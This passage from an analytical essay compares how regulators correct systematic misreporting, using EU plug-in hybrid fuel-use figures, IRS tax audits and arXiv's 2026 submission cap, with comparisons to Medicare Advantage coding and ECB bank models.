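The EU can check the assumption because new cars carry meters that record their fuel use, and the European Environment Agency has collected the readings since 2021. Ariadne (2025), a German research project, compared these readings with the official figures for cars registered from 2021 to 2023. Actual consumption was about 6.0 to 6.2 liters per 100 kilometers, while official consumption fell from 1.7 to 1.25 liters for gasoline models and from 1.4 to 1.0 for diesel ones. The official figures probably fell partly because newer models can go farther on a charge, which raises the electric share that the rules assume.

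The gap in emissions has widened accordingly. Real emissions were 3.5 times the official figures in 2021 and 4.9 times in 2023, according to an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment reported in newmobility.news' *T&E* (2025). Official figures for 2023 cars would still have been about 30 percent too low if they had been corrected using the 2021 gap. The fixed coding adjustment in Medicare Advantage has likewise fallen behind coding inflation.

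The EU is responding uniformly, with the Commission lowering the utility factor in two steps, according to Transport & Environment (2025). The first step applied to new models from 2025 and to existing ones from 2026. Ariadne's researchers consider even this lower factor too optimistic. The Oeko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, notes that some in the debate have proposed suspending further corrections. The UK government planned an "easement" to spare plug-in hybrids the higher official emissions figures, according to Autocar's *UK PHEVs set to avoid Europe-wide CO2 rises*. Company-car buyers there pay less tax on cars with low official emissions.

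A uniform correction suits carmakers' official consumption figures better than it suits Medicare, because every maker's figures are far too low. Ariadne found that actual consumption was four to six times the official figure at every maker. If a regulator multiplied each official figure by five, the results would range from 17 percent too low to 25 percent too high, compared with 75 to 83 percent too low before the correction. In Medicare Advantage, about half the insurers code less intensively than the cut assumes, so a uniform cut increases the error for them.

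Some differences between makers remain. Particle News, a news digest, reports that Porsche's plug-in hybrids had a median electric share of zero, while those from brands such as Kia and Toyota used much less fuel in the mode meant for driving on the battery. The EU could use the meter readings to give each maker its own factor. That would be more accurate, but it would charge makers for their customers' habits, such as company-car drivers never plugging in because their employer pays for fuel.

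Testing individual plug-in hybrids wouldn't have solved the problem, because they perform in the laboratory as their makers say they do. In 2015, by contrast, US regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized the laboratory test and fully controlled nitrogen oxide emissions only during the test. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads with portable instruments. An average correction couldn't have fixed this fairly, because it would also have penalized makers that hadn't cheated.

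The EU added a road test to its approval process and, from 2020, let the Commission test cars already on sale and fine a maker up to €30,000 per car. National authorities must test at least one car for every 40,000 new registrations, or about 260 a year across a market of more than 10 million cars. Such a small sample can be enough because all cars of one model run nearly the same software, so a cheat found in one car is in the others too. By contrast, a sample of medical charts gives only an estimate of the errors in the rest. The fine can also deter cheating when the chance of detection is low. If cheating saves a maker €300 per car, a 1 percent chance of a €30,000 fine per car cancels the gain.

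AI that drafts documents is of little use to a carmaker here, since the official figure comes from a test bench and a formula, and the meter readings provide no evidence that AI has changed anything. The risk is that carmakers build the meters, and Volkswagen showed that a carmaker can program a car to mislead. A regulator can guard against this by driving a few cars with its own instruments.

### Income tax

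A uniform response to tax evasion would raise everyone's rate enough to make up for unreported income. Suppose people report 90 percent of their income on average, and the government raises every rate by a ninth. Total revenue is then correct, but an employee who reports everything pays 11 percent too much, while a business owner who hides half of their income still pays only 56 percent of what they owe. Tax authorities therefore rely on checking individual returns.

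In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) used internal accounts and enforcement records from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, to estimate the revenue from auditing returns from 2010 to 2014. An additional dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half.

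In the first part of the calculation, the researchers measured what audits collect directly. Each dollar spent on audits brought in $2.17 on average, according to a summary by two of the team, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025). For people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income, it brought in $3.20. Audits of this group cost more, but the extra revenue more than made up for it. Boning and colleagues also used a 40 percent fall in the number of audits over the period to estimate the return on the audits the IRS gave up. Those audits had returned more per dollar than the average audit, since they brought in about as much and cost less.

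The second part is what people pay in later years because the IRS once audited them. Boning and colleagues measured it using audits of people the IRS chose at random. The IRS usually picks people who look suspicious, so comparing their later taxes with everyone else's would be misleading. An audit raised at least three times as much in later revenue as it collected at first, and this effect was fairly similar across incomes. Adding three times $3.20 to the original $3.20 gives $12.80, which roughly explains the $12 figure for high earners. That figure excludes any effect on people who comply more because they fear an audit they never get.

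These results depend on choosing audit targets well, and the IRS's choices have fallen heavily on Black taxpayers. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The IRS does not observe race, so it did not select people by race, and the researchers had to estimate a range instead of a single rate.

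An important part of the disparity was among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-income workers that can exceed the tax they owe. Elzayn and colleagues traced much of the difference within that group to a policy of prioritizing wrongly claimed credits over other underpayment. They estimated that choosing the same number of claimants by total underreported tax would lower the share of audited people who are Black and find more unpaid tax. But each audit would cost more, because auditors would spend more time on business income and less on whether a child qualifies as a dependent.

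The target an agency sets for its audits affects which cases it checks. Suppose checking a credit claim costs $180 and finds a $1,500 error 60 percent of the time, while checking a business return costs $500 and finds a $20,000 error 30 percent of the time. An agency that wants its audits to find errors as often as possible will check the credit claims, even though each dollar spent on them finds $5 in errors, compared with $12 for the business returns.

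Medicare's auditors would make the same mistake if they chose contracts by how often codes fail. The burden could then fall on doctors who treat poor and minority patients, even without a race-based rule.

Both studies cover audits from before generative AI, so they cannot show its effects. Fake receipts and expense records should be easier to produce now, but misreporting wages is no easier, because employers report them too.

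### Two papers a month

arXiv is a free server on which scientists in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields post papers before peer review. No state runs it, and it pays nobody, but a posted paper brings its author readers and a public date for the discovery. Volunteer moderators decide whether each submission is suitable. AI has changed this field more than the other three.

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writes for arXiv that one person could once produce only so many papers, an obvious practical limit, and moderators restrained the few who went well beyond it. AI removed that limit. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

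arXiv tried several narrower measures before it turned to a general cap. Gault (2026) lists them for 404 Media, a technology news site. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, and from January 2026 it required new authors to have an endorsement from an existing one. SocArXiv, a separate server for the social sciences, turned away papers about AI for about three months while it wrote a policy, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

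In May 2026 arXiv also introduced a severe penalty for individual cases. An author who submits unchecked AI output risks a year's suspension and may then be limited to submitting peer-reviewed work for a time. The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation," according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson (CERN Courier, 2026). Examples are citations to papers that don't exist and an instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers from an experiment.

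This standard protects honest authors but catches only careless cheats, of whom there are many. *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'*, an Inside Higher Ed article, describes a study by Zhao and colleagues that found nearly 150,000 invented references in preprints posted on four servers in 2025. Checking a database of published papers can expose an invented reference, but an author can search the same database before submitting. Sigurðsson says detection tools soon stop being useful because AI improves and authors react to arXiv's measures.

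On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time, calling the rule a stopgap. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, argues that this is a reason to restrict those authors. The cap also restricts a laboratory that finishes three papers at once or a student posting the chapters of a thesis. A rejected paper counts toward the monthly limit, which gives authors a reason not to submit unusual papers.

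The cap is also easy to avoid because it counts a paper only against the person who submits it, not its co-authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different members submit papers. Avasthi points out that a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, can do the same.

In October, submissions reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 percent more than in September, but October is usually a busy month, and in 2024, with no general cap, submissions rose by about 18 percent between the two months. The cap may have slowed the growth, but something else could also explain the difference, and one month of data isn't enough to tell. The count also doesn't measure whether the papers got better.

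A cap of two papers per person also doesn't limit the total. If everyone kept to it, at least 21,000 people submitted papers in October. That number can grow as AI helps more people write one or two papers each, including people who had never written one.

### Features that decide between the responses

The four fields differ from one another, and from Medicare, in a few features that affect how well each response works.

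| Field | Measurement from outside | Who reports | How much reporters differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank models | Standardized weights, which are crude | 65 banks in the ECB's review | The same assets moved capital ratios by up to two points in either direction |
| Plug-in hybrids | Fuel meters in the cars | A few dozen carmakers | Actual fuel use is four to six times the official figure at every maker |
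| US income tax | Employers' reports of wages, little for business income | More than 150 million returns a year | Wage earners misreport little, business owners much more |
| arXiv | Databases of references, nothing for quality | At least 21,000 submitters a month | A small share cause much of the work |

An outside measurement matters most, because it can make both a large cut and a large audit unnecessary. The IRS estimates that people misreport about 1 percent of their wages, which employers report separately, and more than half of the income that nobody else reports. The same people file both kinds of income under the same penalties. A uniform correction requires only an outside measurement of the average, as with plug-in hybrids. Correcting each reporter requires a measurement of each one that the reporter cannot easily change. Laboratory results could provide this in Medicare for some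 diagnoses, but most illnesses have no comparable outside measurement.

The number of reporters matters less than how many reports each one files. The ECB could inspect 65 banks closely because a single model covers thousands of loans. Similarly, a Medicare Advantage contract is large enough for CMS to extrapolate from 200 people to 50,000. But a taxpayer files one return a year, and the IRS can't bill one person for an error it found in another's return. When reporters are many and small, auditors recover money only from the people they audit and have to rely on deterrence for the rest.

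Whether one correction suits all reporters depends on how much they differ relative to the average error. Carmakers' figures differed widely, but all were far off in the same direction, so one correction helped every figure. Insurers' coding varies by much more than the average excess, so one correction helps some insurers and harms others. Where a few reporters cause most of the problem, as Dietterich says of arXiv, a uniform rule mostly burdens people who didn't cause it.

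Whether rare audits can deter false reporting depends on the size of the penalty. US tax law adds 20 percent to underpaid tax for negligence and 75 percent for fraud. Under the break-even model used for diagnosis codes, a false report that costs nothing to produce would pay unless the chance of detection were above 83 percent with the negligence penalty or 57 percent with the fraud penalty. The IRS audits fewer than one return in 100. Most people still report their wages correctly because employers report them too, but business income has no such check. The EU's fine of €30,000 per car works at a much lower detection rate, and CMS has no comparable penalty for an ordinary unsupported code.

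A severe penalty does more harm when the wrong person is accused, so a regulator can use it only where the proof is very good. Volkswagen's software and an AI model's instruction left in a paper are both proof of that kind. A diagnosis in a signed note usually isn't, whether it is true or false. The ECB avoided this problem by accusing no one. It required a bank to hold more capital until it had fixed its model, which gave a bank that disagreed a reason to produce better evidence and a way to end the requirement. CMS's audits come several years later, when the insurer can only defend the old record.

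The harm from a mistake also depends on who bears it. A large bank can pay specialists to respond to the ECB, but an audit of a low-income worker's tax credit can delay a refund that the family needs for rent. Under arXiv's cap, an honest author with three finished papers has to wait until the next month to post the last one, while an author whom arXiv wrongly suspends cannot post for a year.
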